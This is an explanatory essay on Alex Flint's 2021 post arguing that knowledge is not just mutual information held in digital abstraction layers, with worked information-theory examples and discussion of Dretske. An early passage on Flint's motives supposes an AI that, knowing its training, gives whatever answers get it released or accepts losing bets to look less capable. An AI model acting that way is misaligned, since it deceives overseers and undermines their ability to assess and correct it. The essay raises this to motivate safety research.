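# Alex Flint's "Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers"

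## The question Flint asks and the two definitions he had already rejected

*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* is an essay that Alex Flint, an independent AI alignment researcher, posted in June 2021 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing reasoning and the risks from advanced AI. (AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act as people would want them to.) Flint starts with matter and asks which physical processes amount to something coming to be known. Most philosophers who write on knowledge start instead with a person who believes something, and ask what else must be true for that person to know it.

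The essay is the fourth of six posts in Flint's sequence *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021). The first post introduces the problem and the last reviews earlier writing on it. In each of the four in between, Flint proposes a definition of knowledge and then finds a counterexample. Digital abstraction layers are the third proposal. The fourth, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), is based on action instead of information. Flint reached the third through two simpler ideas, that a map resembles what it maps and that one object can carry information about another, and the essay makes little sense without them.

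### The challenge

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), the opening post of the sequence, Flint asks what it would mean, at the level of physics, to say that knowledge is accumulating in one part of a sealed shipping container. The container holds animals, plants and computers, all moving about and doing things. The region is the part where knowledge is said to accumulate, the environment is everything else in the container, and a configuration is the complete physical state of either one at a given moment.

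Flint asks the same question about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Someone draws a line around some of the cells and makes the same claim about them. Whoever tests the claim does not know how the supposed knowledge is encoded, what mechanism does the computing, or where an agent might end and its surroundings begin.

Flint wants necessary and sufficient conditions for the accumulation of knowledge. Anything that steers the future towards a goal must meet them. The conditions must refer only to physics and assume no structure inside or outside the region. They cannot use "agent" or "computer" as basic terms, though a definition can build these up from physical terms, and Flint uses humans and robots freely as examples. A definition can be impractical to apply, even requiring a vast number of simulations, as long as it gives the right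 answers.

These demands come from a worry about AI systems that nobody designed in detail. Developers produce them by training, an automated search that keeps whatever performs well, and may understand little of how they work inside. Flint's working hypothesis is that an entity needs knowledge of its environment before it can have power over it, so recognising knowledge would give some warning of power. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly builds a sophisticated model of human psychology. He would be concerned even if it never acted on the model, and might switch the vacuum off. He would be less concerned if it had only recorded some videos of people.

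Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that applies directly to a system's internals, because asking a system what it knows may not work. A system that had come to understand its own training might give whatever answers would get it released. One commenter suggested also offering the system bets. Flint agreed that betting is a good measure where it is available, but said the system might accept losing bets to look less capable than it is. He conceded that the definition he wanted may be impossible, and that he may be stretching the word "knowledge", by which he means information in a form ready for use in action.

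Flint also has a more theoretical motive. A ball rolling down a hill, a computer converging on the square root of two and a team of people building a house all reach a narrow range of end states despite disturbances along the way, but only the builders accumulate knowledge as they go. If that is what sets the builders apart, a physical account of knowledge might help explain what an agent is without assuming agents from the start.

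### Three terms from information theory

Flint's first three definitions all depend on how well one thing predicts another, and information theory has standard measures of this. Scarlett's *CS5275 Lecture 8* (2025), a set of university lecture notes, defines these measures.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), then learning that value provides log₂(1/p(x)) bits of information, and the entropy is the average of this over all the values:

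H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Suppose an object in the container is equally likely to be in any of eight places. The entropy of its position is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to locate it.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Suppose four of the eight places are in the left half of the container and four are in the right, and Y is a note of which half the object is in. Reading the note leaves four possible places, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Independent variables have zero mutual information. The mutual information of a variable with itself equals its entropy, because learning the variable leaves no uncertainty about it.

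The data processing inequality is a theorem about what computation can do to these quantities. If Z depends on X only through Y, so that whatever produces Z works from Y without another look at X, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Suppose a blurred photograph shows only which half of the container the object is in, and so has 1 bit of mutual information with the object's position. A program may sharpen the photograph or analyze it for a week, but its output will still have at most 1 bit. If the program always prints "left", its output has 0 bits. Flint's main argument against digital abstraction layers relies on this theorem.

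### Resemblance between map and territory

Under the first and most literal definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when something in the region increasingly resembles the world around it. A sheet of paper in the container would qualify if its marks matched the layout of the container's contents more and more closely. So would the charts on an old sailing ship whose crew is drawing the nearby coast.

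Flint makes "looks like" fairly precise. One could convert a street map and a picture of the same ground to greyscale, then plot the brightness of each point on the map against the brightness of the matching point in the picture. If the two resemble each other, brightness on the map gives some information about brightness on the ground. The method also applies to things other than pictures. In a military planning room, one could plot the figurines' positions on the table against the coordinates of real cities and buildings. In the Game of Life, one could compare the on-off pattern inside a region with the pattern on the whole board.

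A map stored in computer memory is a counterexample to the definition of knowledge as resemblance, because it can hold knowledge without resembling the coast it describes. The file may be as accurate as any chart, but the memory cells that hold it are not arranged in the shape of the coast, so comparing the two point by point would reveal nothing. The cells are related to the coastline through a code that is not visible in their layout.

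Even if the definition allows for codes, it still fails when we test only a single configuration. For any string of bits and any coastline, some code turns the string into the coastline, even if the bits are random. The real file is different because it would have changed if the coast had been different, which we can see only by comparing many cases.

### Mutual information between region and environment

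Under the second definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when the mutual information between the region's configuration and the environment's rises over time. Mutual information is a property of probability distributions, so nobody can calculate it from a single snapshot. Flint's procedure is to run many simulations of the system and record how the region's configuration varies with the environment's.

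Flint tries the mutual information definition on a computer with a camera that scans a container for a certain object and then stores the object's location. Suppose this is repeated many times, with the object's position varying among eight places. Before the scan, the computer's memory bears no relation to the object's position, so the mutual information between them is zero. After the scan, it is 3 bits. Any encoding that gives each place its own pattern of memory cells yields the same figure, and the person running the test doesn't need to know that the thing is a computer. This definition therefore handles the case of the file, which the resemblance definition could not.

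This definition counts far too many things as knowledge. The light that carries the object's image to the camera also falls on the computer's case. Each photon that strikes the case may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, and over time these changes leave an imprint that depends on where the object is. By this definition, the case might know the object's position as well as the computer does. Flint also gives the example of a rock orbiting the Earth, which accumulates an enormous amount of information about human affairs from the photons that bounce off the planet and hit the rock's surface.

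Self-knowledge causes a different problem. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is surely learning something. But the mutual information between the computer and itself is just the computer's entropy, and Flint concludes that this stays constant no matter how much of the diagram is finished. A rock is likewise a perfect map of itself. Measuring the mutual information between the region and the whole system does not help, because the whole system includes the region, so the result is again the region's entropy.

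The word "constant" is a little too strong, since a computer's entropy across many simulations can rise as it takes in varied data. However, the measure depends only on how varied the computer's configurations are, not on what they are about, so a memory filling up with random noise would count as growing self-knowledge. One reader asked whether some part of the computer might be accumulating knowledge about the whole, which is a fair partial repair. If the region is only the memory that holds the diagram, the processor is part of the environment and the mutual information rises as it should. But this gives no way to describe the computer as a whole coming to know itself.

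Flint concludes from these cases that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, and that the missing element has to do with whether the information is useful and accessible. The commenter who had proposed bets instead accepted that a rock, considered as a quantum object, knows about human affairs, because anyone who examined it for long enough could recover them, though the same rock considered as an ordinary lump of stone does not. Flint granted that the information might be recoverable, but replied that the rock is like a vacuum cleaner with some videos on its disk. It contains the raw material for knowledge of people, but nothing in it is ready to act on that material.

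Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at the AI laboratory DeepMind, objected that whether the case and the rock hold the information at all depends on what else is uncertain. He compared this to the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. Suppose A is one bit of the message, B is one bit of the key, and C is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of A, then so is C, and C on its own has no mutual information with A. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* include the same calculation, which gives 0 bits without the key and 1 bit with it.

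Now let A be the object's position, B all the other light and heat that reaches the case, and C the case's final state. If B varies unpredictably from one simulation to the next, the object can affect the case every time and still leave almost no information about its position in C. Varma acknowledged that for an observer who was more certain about B, the imprints on the case would count as accumulating knowledge, as they do on photographic film.

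This weakens the counterexample but does not refute it. The mutual information falls to zero only if the noise is perfectly uniform. When noise flips a fair bit with probability 0.4, a formula in Scarlett gives about 0.03 bits of mutual information. One such imprint provides almost no information, but the surface of a computer case has an enormous number of atoms. If the noise acts on each of them independently, a majority vote among a thousand such imprints would be wrong less than once in a million. Noise that affects the whole surface at once, such as that from a flickering lamp, would not average out this way.

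The objection is a bigger problem for the definition itself. If only the object's position varies between simulations, all differences in the case are due to the object, and the case's microscopic state can fully determine that position. If the background varies too, the mutual information falls. Flint wanted a fact about a physical system, but mutual information provides one only after someone has chosen which other versions of the system to compare it with.

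Other readers noticed that the memory and the case also differ in how finely they must be measured. Reading the object's position off the case would take extremely fine measurements, and the imprint should disappear with slightly coarser ones, while the contents of a memory cell can still be read from much coarser measurements. Similarly, moving a rock on the moon by the width of a couple of atoms will change the imprints it takes on, but moving a ship by the same distance will not change the chart it produces.

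A definition that sorts configurations into coarse groups before measuring mutual information might therefore include the computer and exclude the case and the rock. But under Flint's rules, something other than an observer's convenience in reading the groups has to determine them. He next proposes finding them in how the system itself changes from one moment to the next.

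## What a digital abstraction layer is

In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint sorts a system's detailed physical states, or low-level configurations, into groups he calls high-level configurations. The grouping is a digital abstraction layer if knowing the system's current group is enough to predict its next group, which is not true of most groupings.

### The definition as a formula

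Flint gives the definition only in words, but it is easy to write out for a system that changes in steps and without randomness. Let T be the rule that takes each configuration x to the next one, and let f(x) be the group that x belongs to. Then f is a digital abstraction layer if there is some rule U, acting on groups alone, such that for every x

f(T(x)) = U(f(x))

On the left, the system takes a step and then we look up its group, while on the right we look up the group first and then apply U to it. The two sides can agree for every x only if all configurations in a group move to the same next group. If one moved to group B and another to group C, no rule about groups could be right for both. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, use the same equation to decide when a coarse description of a system counts as a level in its own right.

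For example, a system might have four configurations, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and move forward one place at each step, returning from 3 to 0, so that T(x) = x + 1 mod 4. We can group the configurations by parity. The even configurations, 0 and 2, move to the odd configurations 1 and 3, which in turn move to 2 and 0. U therefore switches from one group to the other at each step, and the grouping qualifies as a digital abstraction layer.

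Another grouping puts 0 and 1 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other. From 0 the system moves to 1 and stays in its group, but from 1 it moves to 2 and leaves. Someone who knows only that the system is in the first group cannot tell whether its next move will keep it there. This grouping therefore fails, even though it is just as discrete as parity, with two groups of two.

### Flint's examples

Flint's first example is computer memory. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, which he sorts into two groups, "high" and "low". Anyone who knows the group of every cell knows which instruction the computer will process next, and can therefore work out what the memory will contain afterwards. Knowing the group of a single cell isn't enough to predict its next value, because that depends on what the processor writes into it.

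For DNA, the low-level configurations are arrangements of a small collection of atoms, and the groups are the four bases A, C, G and T. Two yes-or-no questions pick out one base from four, so each base holds two bits (if all four are equally likely), far fewer than specifying every atom would take. The example mainly shows how to count bits once the groups are chosen. Flint gives no rule for predicting a later sequence of bases from an earlier one, so he shows that DNA is discrete but not that it is predictable. An undisturbed strand does keep its bases, but a stone keeps its carving in the same way. When a cell copies the strand, the result also depends on molecules that the grouping leaves out.

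The clearest case is a giant pattern in Conway's Game of Life that simulates the Game of Life. Each cell of the simulated board is a region of many thousands of ordinary cells, and machinery between the regions carries signals from one to the next. Flint groups the ordinary boards by the simulated board they display. We know U completely in this case because it is the rule of Life.

The formula needs two adjustments to fit this case. One simulated step takes many ordinary steps, so T has to stand for that whole stretch of time. Most ordinary boards don't display a simulated board, so the formula can cover only those that do. For DNA, Flint similarly ignores arrangements of atoms that are not one of the four bases.

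By contrast, Flint groups Life boards by whether each row has an even or odd number of live cells, and says that a board's group does not predict its group at the next step. A small example confirms this. In Life, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Two boards each have two adjacent live cells in one row and two in the row below. On the first board, the four cells form a square, which never changes. On the second, the lower pair is one place further right, and after one step both rows have three live cells. The boards start in the same group, since every row has an even number of live cells, but end up in different ones.

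Parity works well under other rules. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) discuss a ring of cells in which each cell's next value is the sum, modulo 2, of its own value and those of its two neighbours. Each cell's value therefore counts three times towards the next total. Tripling a number doesn't change whether it is odd or even, so the parity of the whole ring never changes.

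### Noise, memory and degrees of predictability

Flint's definition requires certainty, which no physical computer provides, because heat or a stray particle can flip a bit. An older idea, lumpability, applies to systems with randomness. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called a grouping of these states lumpable if, for any groups A and B, the total probability of moving into B is the same from every state in A. Their theorem, which Atay and colleagues restate, is that the groups form a Markov chain of their own exactly when this condition holds. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) specifies that the groups must form a Markov chain for every starting distribution. When all the probabilities are 0 or 1, lumpability is the same as Flint's condition.

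Suppose the four-state system moves forward with probability 0.9 and stays where it is with probability 0.1. The chance of moving from even to odd is 0.9 from either even state, and the same is true from odd to even. Parity is therefore still lumpable, even though the next group can't be predicted with certainty. The other grouping is still not lumpable, because the chance of leaving its first group is 0 from state 0 and 0.9 from state 1.

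Rosas and colleagues give a more physical example, a model of gas molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one of the n molecules is chosen at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, the chance that this number falls by one is qz/n regardless of which molecules they are, so the count is lumpable. With 40 molecules, there are about a trillion arrangements but only 41 possible counts.

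This can save a lot of computation. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) considers an observer who tracks the 40 molecules through noisy measurements. A supercomputer would take about fourteen days to update the probabilities of all the arrangements once, but only a few femtoseconds to update the probabilities of the counts. Tracking only the counts would discard some of the information in the measurements.

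Lumpability is all or nothing, but predictability comes in degrees. Atay and colleagues measure how many bits the detailed state adds to a prediction of the next group when the current group is already known:

H(next group | current group) − H(next group | current state)

In the original four-state system, with all states equally likely, this is 0 bits for parity. For the grouping {0,1}, {2,3} it is 1 bit, because the current group leaves the next group completely uncertain, while the current state determines it. An ordinary computer would presumably score very close to zero. This score seems to describe the computer better than Flint's strict definition, which a single possible bit flip would violate.

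Rosas and colleagues use a related condition called informational closure, which holds when a system's detailed past predicts its future groups no better than its past groups do. Because this condition lets the observer remember earlier groups, the grouping {0,1}, {2,3} is informationally closed even though it fails Flint's test. If the system has just entered the first group, it must be in state 0 and will stay for another step. If it was already in that group a step ago, it must be in state 1 and will leave on the next step.

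Rosas and colleagues also define computational closure. Any random sequence has a smallest machine that predicts its future as well as its entire past would. They compare the machine for the detailed states with the machine for the groups, and call the grouping computationally closed if merging states of the first machine produces the second. Every informationally closed grouping of current states is also computationally closed, but the converse is false.

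Their counterexample has four states, numbered 1 to 4. States 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, while 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If the groups are {1,2} and {3,4}, and all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups looks like tosses of a fair coin. The smallest machine for predicting a fair coin has one state, and merging all four states produces that machine, so the grouping is computationally closed. But the detailed state determines the next group exactly. Computational closure is a weaker requirement than Flint's, and a grouping can meet it without computing anything.

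Flint points out that engineers design computers so that the grouping into high and low will be predictive. Rosas shows that such groupings can also arise from symmetry, without a designer. If swapping certain states leaves the rules of motion unchanged, grouping the interchangeable states together gives an informationally closed description. In the four-state system, swapping 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 leaves the rules unchanged, so the groups are the even and odd numbers. In the gas, the molecules are interchangeable.

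Rosas also tested this on a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that recalls stored patterns. He trained networks of 400 neurons on the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Groupings based on these symmetries predicted their own value 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did. Symmetry is sufficient for a predictive grouping but not necessary.

### Groupings that pass too easily

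Flint does not try his definition on extreme cases, and several groupings pass that have nothing to do with computers.

The first puts every configuration into one group. The next group is then always the same as the current one, so the formula holds for any system. This is harmless, because a single group has zero entropy and so cannot carry information about anything.

Giving every configuration its own group is more troublesome. U is then just T, so the formula holds for any deterministic system taken as a whole. This grouping ignores no detail, so it brings back the measure of raw physical states, under which a rock counts as knowing about human affairs. It usually fails for a region on its own, because the region's next configuration also depends on light and heat from outside.

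Static marks also meet the definition. If we group sheets of paper by the text written on them, each sheet will be in the same group tomorrow as it is today. A scratch on a rock qualifies too, as does a chemical bond that a photon has broken, as long as it stays broken. These marks can carry a lot of information about what made them, unlike the single group that includes everything.

The stricter theory does not exclude lasting marks. Rosas and colleagues prove that any unchanging quantity is informationally closed. They dismiss such a quantity as computationally trivial if it has the same value in every run, and they dismiss pure noise too. But if the value differs from run to run and then persists, as a scratch does, they count it as stored information. Flint hoped that digital abstraction layers would capture what makes information useful and accessible, but a mark can be perfectly predictable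 even if nothing in the shipping container could ever read it.

### Why a learning machine needs inputs

The definition is also too strict, because it excludes machines that learn. Let E be a fact about the outside world that stays fixed, such as the position of an object, and let G₁ and G₂ be a layer's current and next groups. Since G₂ = U(G₁), the next group depends on E only through the current one. The data processing inequality then gives

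I(E;G₂) ≤ I(E;G₁)

A layer that starts with no information about the object's position will never gain any. Adding noise that is independent of E does not change this.

Flint gives a computer that scans for an object with a camera as an example of a digital abstraction layer, but it doesn't meet his definition. The scan takes the computer's memory from 0 to 3 bits of information about the object's position, which the theorem rules out. The definition also rules it out directly. If the computer starts twice with identical memory contents but the object in two different places, the contents differ after the scan, so two configurations in the same group have moved into different groups. Flint argues that the next high-level configuration is predictable because we know which instruction the processor will read. That is true for an instruction that adds two stored numbers, but not for one that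 reads the camera.

One repair is to extend the layer to include the object, so that the memory and the object's position together predict what the memory will hold next. The layer as a whole then has all 3 bits from the start, and only the part of it in the computer's memory gains any. This requires a predictive grouping of everything the camera might see. It is simpler to let U take an input. If e is whatever reaches the machine from outside during a step, and g(e) is its group, such as a set of pixel values, the condition becomes

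f(T(x, e)) = U(f(x), g(e))

Information about E can now increase, by at most the entropy of g(e) at each step. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study machines of this kind, called transducers, whose next state and output depend on the current state and an input. They use maps between states, inputs and outputs to reduce one transducer to a simpler one. They want to build simulated worlds that require less computation for testing AI agents, but the same mathematics applies to a computer with a camera.

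Allowing inputs also makes the definition easier to satisfy. If every configuration of a rock is its own group and every pattern of incoming photons is its own input, the laws of physics serve as U and the rock satisfies the definition. Requiring coarser groups would probably exclude the faint imprints of light on the rock, but not a carving. It also wouldn't exclude a computer that only adds each camera image to a file, since the old contents and the new image fully determine what the file will contain next.

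## The proposed definition of knowledge and the arguments against it

In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint proposes that a region's knowledge is the mutual information between the high-level configurations of a digital abstraction layer inside it and the low-level configurations of the whole system. If G is the layer's current high-level configuration and L is the complete physical state of the container and everything in it, the region's knowledge is I(G;L), and knowledge accumulates when this number rises. The previous definition used raw physical states for both the region and the world, while this one keeps them for the world but describes the region only by the layer's high-level configuration.

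Flint hoped the definition would count as knowledge what a genome records about the environment of an organism's ancestors, what a computer stores, and what a brain holds in its synapses (the connections between nerve cells), but not the imprints of stray photons. A photon that strikes a memory cell may disturb a few electrons, but the cell normally keeps its "high" or "low" value, so G doesn't change and the imprint adds nothing to the score. The definition excludes imprints on a rock less reliably, because any lasting mark can form its own layer.

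### The entropy objection

A reader pointed out in the comments that G is a function of L. Each complete physical state belongs to exactly one group, so anyone who knows L also knows G, and H(G|L) is zero. Therefore

I(G;L) = H(G) − H(G|L) = H(G)

The score is just the entropy of the layer, so it depends on how much the layer's groups vary between simulations, not on whether they vary with anything outside.

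Suppose a computer has eight memory cells that are blank at the start of every simulation. In one set of simulations, the computer uses a camera to find out which of 256 places an object is in and writes the answer in the eight cells. In another set, it never looks at the object and a circuit inside the computer fills the cells with eight random bits. The score rises from 0 to 8 bits in both sets.

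Flint had expected layers to solve the problem of self-knowledge, where a computer that draws its own circuit diagram scores no better than a rock. He suggested that an entity gains self-knowledge when the mutual information between its own high-level and low-level configurations increases. But the entity's low-level configuration determines its high-level one, so their mutual information is again only the entropy of the high-level configuration. If the processor has one of 16 equally likely designs, the finished diagram adds 4 bits, but storing four random bits would add just as much. If every simulation uses the same processor, the finished diagram is always the same and adds nothing. Flint replied that he had overlooked this point and that layers were not the neat solution he had thought they were.

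Flint conceded the objection for self-knowledge, but it applies equally to his main definition, because the whole system includes the region. His example of a computer looking for an object avoids the objection only because he uses the environment there instead of the whole system. The repaired score is I(G;E), where E is the low-level configuration of everything outside the region. With this score, the eight observed bits still count as 8 and the eight random bits count as 0.

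The random bits count as 0 only if the noise comes from inside the region. If heat from outside flips the cells, the flips are an imprint of the environment, like the marks light leaves on the computer's case, but they are in the digital abstraction layer.

The repair also excludes self-knowledge, since a computer's processor is not part of its environment. Another problem is timing. If someone removes the object and no trace of it remains, a memory of where it stood has no mutual information with the present environment. The same is true of a genome adapted to a climate that has vanished. The rest of this section therefore compares the region with the environment as it was when the information came in, which is fairer.

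### The data recorder

Flint's main argument is about a computer that records every image from its camera and does nothing else with them. It has three premises:

1. If the definition is right, a system's knowledge of its environment is I(G;E).
2. Deriving a model from stored observations, without making new ones, never increases I(G;E).
3. Deriving such a model sometimes increases a system's knowledge.

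It follows that the definition is wrong.

Deriving a model adds no mutual information, by the data processing inequality, because the program that builds the model works only from what is already in the memory. The program may contain facts about the environment that its designers put there, but those facts were also in the memory, so they were already counted.

Suppose the camera's view contains an object in one of 16 equally likely places and 100 lights, each independently on or off with equal probability. There are 16 × 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, so an image has log₂ 16 + 100 = 104 bits of mutual information with the scene. A recorder that stores the image keeps all 104 bits. A second computer uses the image to locate the object, stores the location and deletes the image, which leaves it with 4 bits. By Flint's definition, this computer has lost most of its knowledge, though a robot arm could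 use those 4 bits directly to pick up the object.

Flint writes that, on the mutual information view, exchanging the data for a model is "always a net decrease in knowledge". This is too strong, because the score can stay the same. The second computer could convert the image into a table of the object's place and the state of each light, then delete the image and still have 104 bits. It could also keep the image and store the object's place next to it, which again makes 104 bits because the place already follows from the image. Flint is more accurate in his conclusion, where he says that the score never increases.

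The argument works just as well with the weaker statement, since it needs only one case in which knowledge goes up and the score does not. The computer that keeps its image is a better example than the one that deletes it, because nobody can object that it has lost some knowledge about the lights. It has everything it had before, plus an answer it can use, and its score is still 104.

Going back to I(G;L) would not fix the definition. A program without randomness cannot increase the entropy of the memory it works on, so the score would still not go up. Using random numbers can increase the entropy, but only by leaving some of that randomness in the memory, and this noise would then count as knowledge under the definition.

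Flint gives another version of the counterexample in his preview of the sequence. He says that, by this definition, a computer recording everything would gain more knowledge than a human who cannot recall what they observed but can build models and act on them. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, makes the same comparison in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the sequence, using a video camera instead of a computer.

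This version is easier to picture but weaker. It assumes that a camera has more mutual information with its surroundings than a brain does, but neither Flint nor Shah gives figures for this. People who cannot recall an observation may still carry many traces of it in their synapses. Even if the camera does have more mutual information, a defender of the definition could reply that it has seen more. That reply doesn't work when one computer turns its own recordings into a model, because the observations are the same before and after.

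In his next post, Flint says that a go-kart with a data recorder has more mutual information with its environment than one that models the turns ahead. That is true only if the second go-kart does not also keep its recordings.

### Accepting that recorders know things

A defender of the definition can deny that deriving a model adds knowledge. duck_master, the commenter who suggested betting, came close to this in an exchange with Flint. He held that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge about the world, and that Flint's supposed counterexamples are all real cases of knowledge. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view. duck_master replied that knowledge is never entirely absent, but that an object can lack knowledge of a particular fact if it has no relationship to that fact.

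However, duck_master also raised a case that his view cannot handle. He did not know that 384,384 × 20,201 is 7,764,941,184 until he typed the multiplication into a calculator. The product is the same in every possible simulation, so its entropy is zero and nothing can have mutual information with it. For abstract facts like this, duck_master relied on questions and bets instead. But deriving a model from data also means working out what follows from what one already has. If a calculation can add knowledge in arithmetic, it seems that it could also add knowledge when it starts from a camera image.

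Flint replied that he was looking for information that is ready for action, and duck_master tried to define that too. He suggested that a thing has actionable knowledge of a fact if it contains a representation of the fact simple enough for an agent with access to it to act on easily. His example of knowledge that is not actionable was a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes. A hash is a code computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it.

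Flint replied that simplicity cannot be the whole answer. Someone might record the moon's path over many nights by carving marks into a piece of wood. The marks are a very simple representation, but they do not contain actionable knowledge in the way a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does, even if the textbook is a PDF with a much more complicated encoding.

The example works against duck_master's proposal, but it doesn't show that the textbook is more useful for every purpose. A traveller planning a night journey might do better with the wood, because the textbook doesn't give the moon's position. Another commenter, Chris_Leong, doubted that knowledge has a good definition independent of goals. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts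 about the universe and designed so that any intelligent species could decode it.

Mutual information handles the moon example worse than Flint's reply suggests. Suppose the moon's starting position varies between simulations, while the laws of physics and the text of the book stay the same. The carvings vary with the moon's path and so have mutual information with it, while the book has none because it never varies. One could give the book some mutual information by also varying the laws of physics, but Flint's procedure runs many simulations of a single physical system, which has one set of laws.

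### Dretske on losing information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge on information theory. He gives a reason to accept that a system can gain knowledge while its mutual information falls.

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) gives the example of the oil-pressure light on a car's dashboard. The light is a digital device because only two of its states, on and off, carry information, and differences in brightness do not matter. This is much like Flint's grouping of a memory cell's states into high and low. But Dretske also uses "digital" in a sense of his own. A picture of an apple carries the information that it is an apple, but mixed with information about its colour, size and whatever lies next to it, which he calls analog coding. The statement "That is an apple" carries the same information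 in digital form, without the rest.

Dretske holds that a system recognises or classifies something only once it has discarded excess information. For example, a program that reads the letter A has to ignore the letter's size, colour and orientation. If a computer could only pass on the information it received, he writes, "it could not be credited with recognizing anything at all".

In Dretske's sense, then, a camera image in a computer's memory is analog, even though it consists of zeros and ones. The program that writes down the object's location and discards the data about the 100 lights has converted the location to digital form. Reducing 104 bits to 4 is part of how the program comes to recognise where the object is. Dretske is stricter about the recorder than Flint, who thinks it reasonable to say that a recorder gains some knowledge.

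The discarding does not have to erase the original. Someone who glances around a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without believing that there are 28. Dretske says the number is contained in what they saw, but they have not extracted it. If they could count the people from a perfect memory of the scene, they would learn the number without taking in anything new, just as the computer can work out where the object is from the image it kept.

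Losing information is not enough for knowledge. A program that kept only the states of four lights would also end up with 4 bits, and would know nothing about the object. Mutual information cannot distinguish the two programs because it measures the amount of information, not what the information is about. Dretske makes this point about information theory in general. One can average the amounts of information in two messages, but not their contents, such as the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

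Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information, and limits the definition to what people and animals perceive. Suppose your friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. You know your friend is at the door if this pattern makes you believe it, but not if any knock would have made you believe it, even though the knocks carried the same information. To apply this test, you have to find out which physical feature of the signal caused the belief, and mutual information alone doesn't show that.

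He also sets a higher standard for information. A signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal, is 1. A signal with a 6% chance of error can still have a lot of mutual information with its source, but it doesn't meet this standard. The standard is meant to exclude beliefs that are true by luck, which had been a problem for philosophers who defined knowledge as justified true belief. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (*Synthese*, 1990) argues that the theory still fails as an account of knowledge, and that it seems impossible to tighten without bringing back some notion of justification. That would be awkward for Flint too, because it is hard to define justification without mentioning someone who has reasons.

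Flint complained that philosophers of knowledge assume there are subjects with beliefs, and apparently never consider starting from a mechanical universe instead. He said he was relying mainly on one encyclopedia article and asked for corrections.

Dretske's work is a clear counterexample to the complaint. He refused to start from fully developed minds because that would assume what he wanted to explain. He held that information existed before minds and that minds developed out of it. His definition of knowledge mentions belief, but he tries to explain belief in terms of internal structures that acquire the function of carrying a certain kind of information during learning. If a child who has learned to respond to birds calls an airplane a bird, the child has a false belief, because the airplane has triggered a structure that developed to signal birds.

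It is less clear whether this would satisfy Flint. Dretske calls it a miracle that children learn to identify birds at all, so his theory gives no method for finding such a structure in a shipping container full of unknown machinery. He also admits that the choice of which conditions to treat as fixed when working out what information a signal carries is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. Flint has the same difficulty when he chooses which simulations to compare.

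### Insufficient but perhaps necessary

Flint concluded that mutual information is not sufficient for knowledge, with or without layers. He thought mutual information between the region and its environment seemed necessary, and that the layer-based version was "perhaps" necessary too. He was unsure whether layers are fundamentally related to knowledge.

The case that knowledge requires digital abstraction layers is weak. Flint counts the brain among his examples but does not propose any way to group its states, let alone one in which each group predicts the next. Synapses vary continuously in strength, and perhaps no coarse grouping of them predicts what the brain will do. One could still give every physical state its own group, but then the layer would add nothing to the earlier definition.

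It is more plausible that mutual information is necessary for knowledge, though not for every kind. Someone can know the product of two numbers, or a law of nature, that is the same in every simulation and so has no mutual information with anything. Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, also says that information is necessary for knowledge, but his earlier definition covers only facts that could have been otherwise. For those facts, the requirement is hard to deny. For example, a computer does not know where the object is if its memory would be the same wherever the object was.

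## Whether action or computation can separate a model from a recording

A digital abstraction layer needs a rule that turns its current group into the next one, so a region that has one must compute something, however simple. Flint's measure counts only the bits the layer holds, not any computation the region has done on them. For example, 3,233 is the product of the primes 53 and 61 and of no other primes. A memory that holds the product therefore carries the same information as one that holds the two factors, and has the same mutual information with everything else. But someone who has only the product must search for the factors. Trying the primes from 2 upwards finds 53 on the sixteenth attempt. If each prime had three hundred digits, multiplying them would still be quick, but no published method would recover them from the product on an ordinary computer in a human lifetime.

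A recording and a model may differ in the same way. Several of Flint's readers pursued this idea, but Flint wrote about action instead in his next post.

### Knowledge as sensitivity to the environment

Flint describes a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to transmit only one message. At first it has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it combines its observations into an estimate, it commits to one position and will fail if the satellite is anywhere else. Similarly, someone who learns to use a search engine copes better in most circumstances, but worse in a world where search engines give false answers. Flint suggests that a system accumulates knowledge as its performance becomes more sensitive to the state of its environment.

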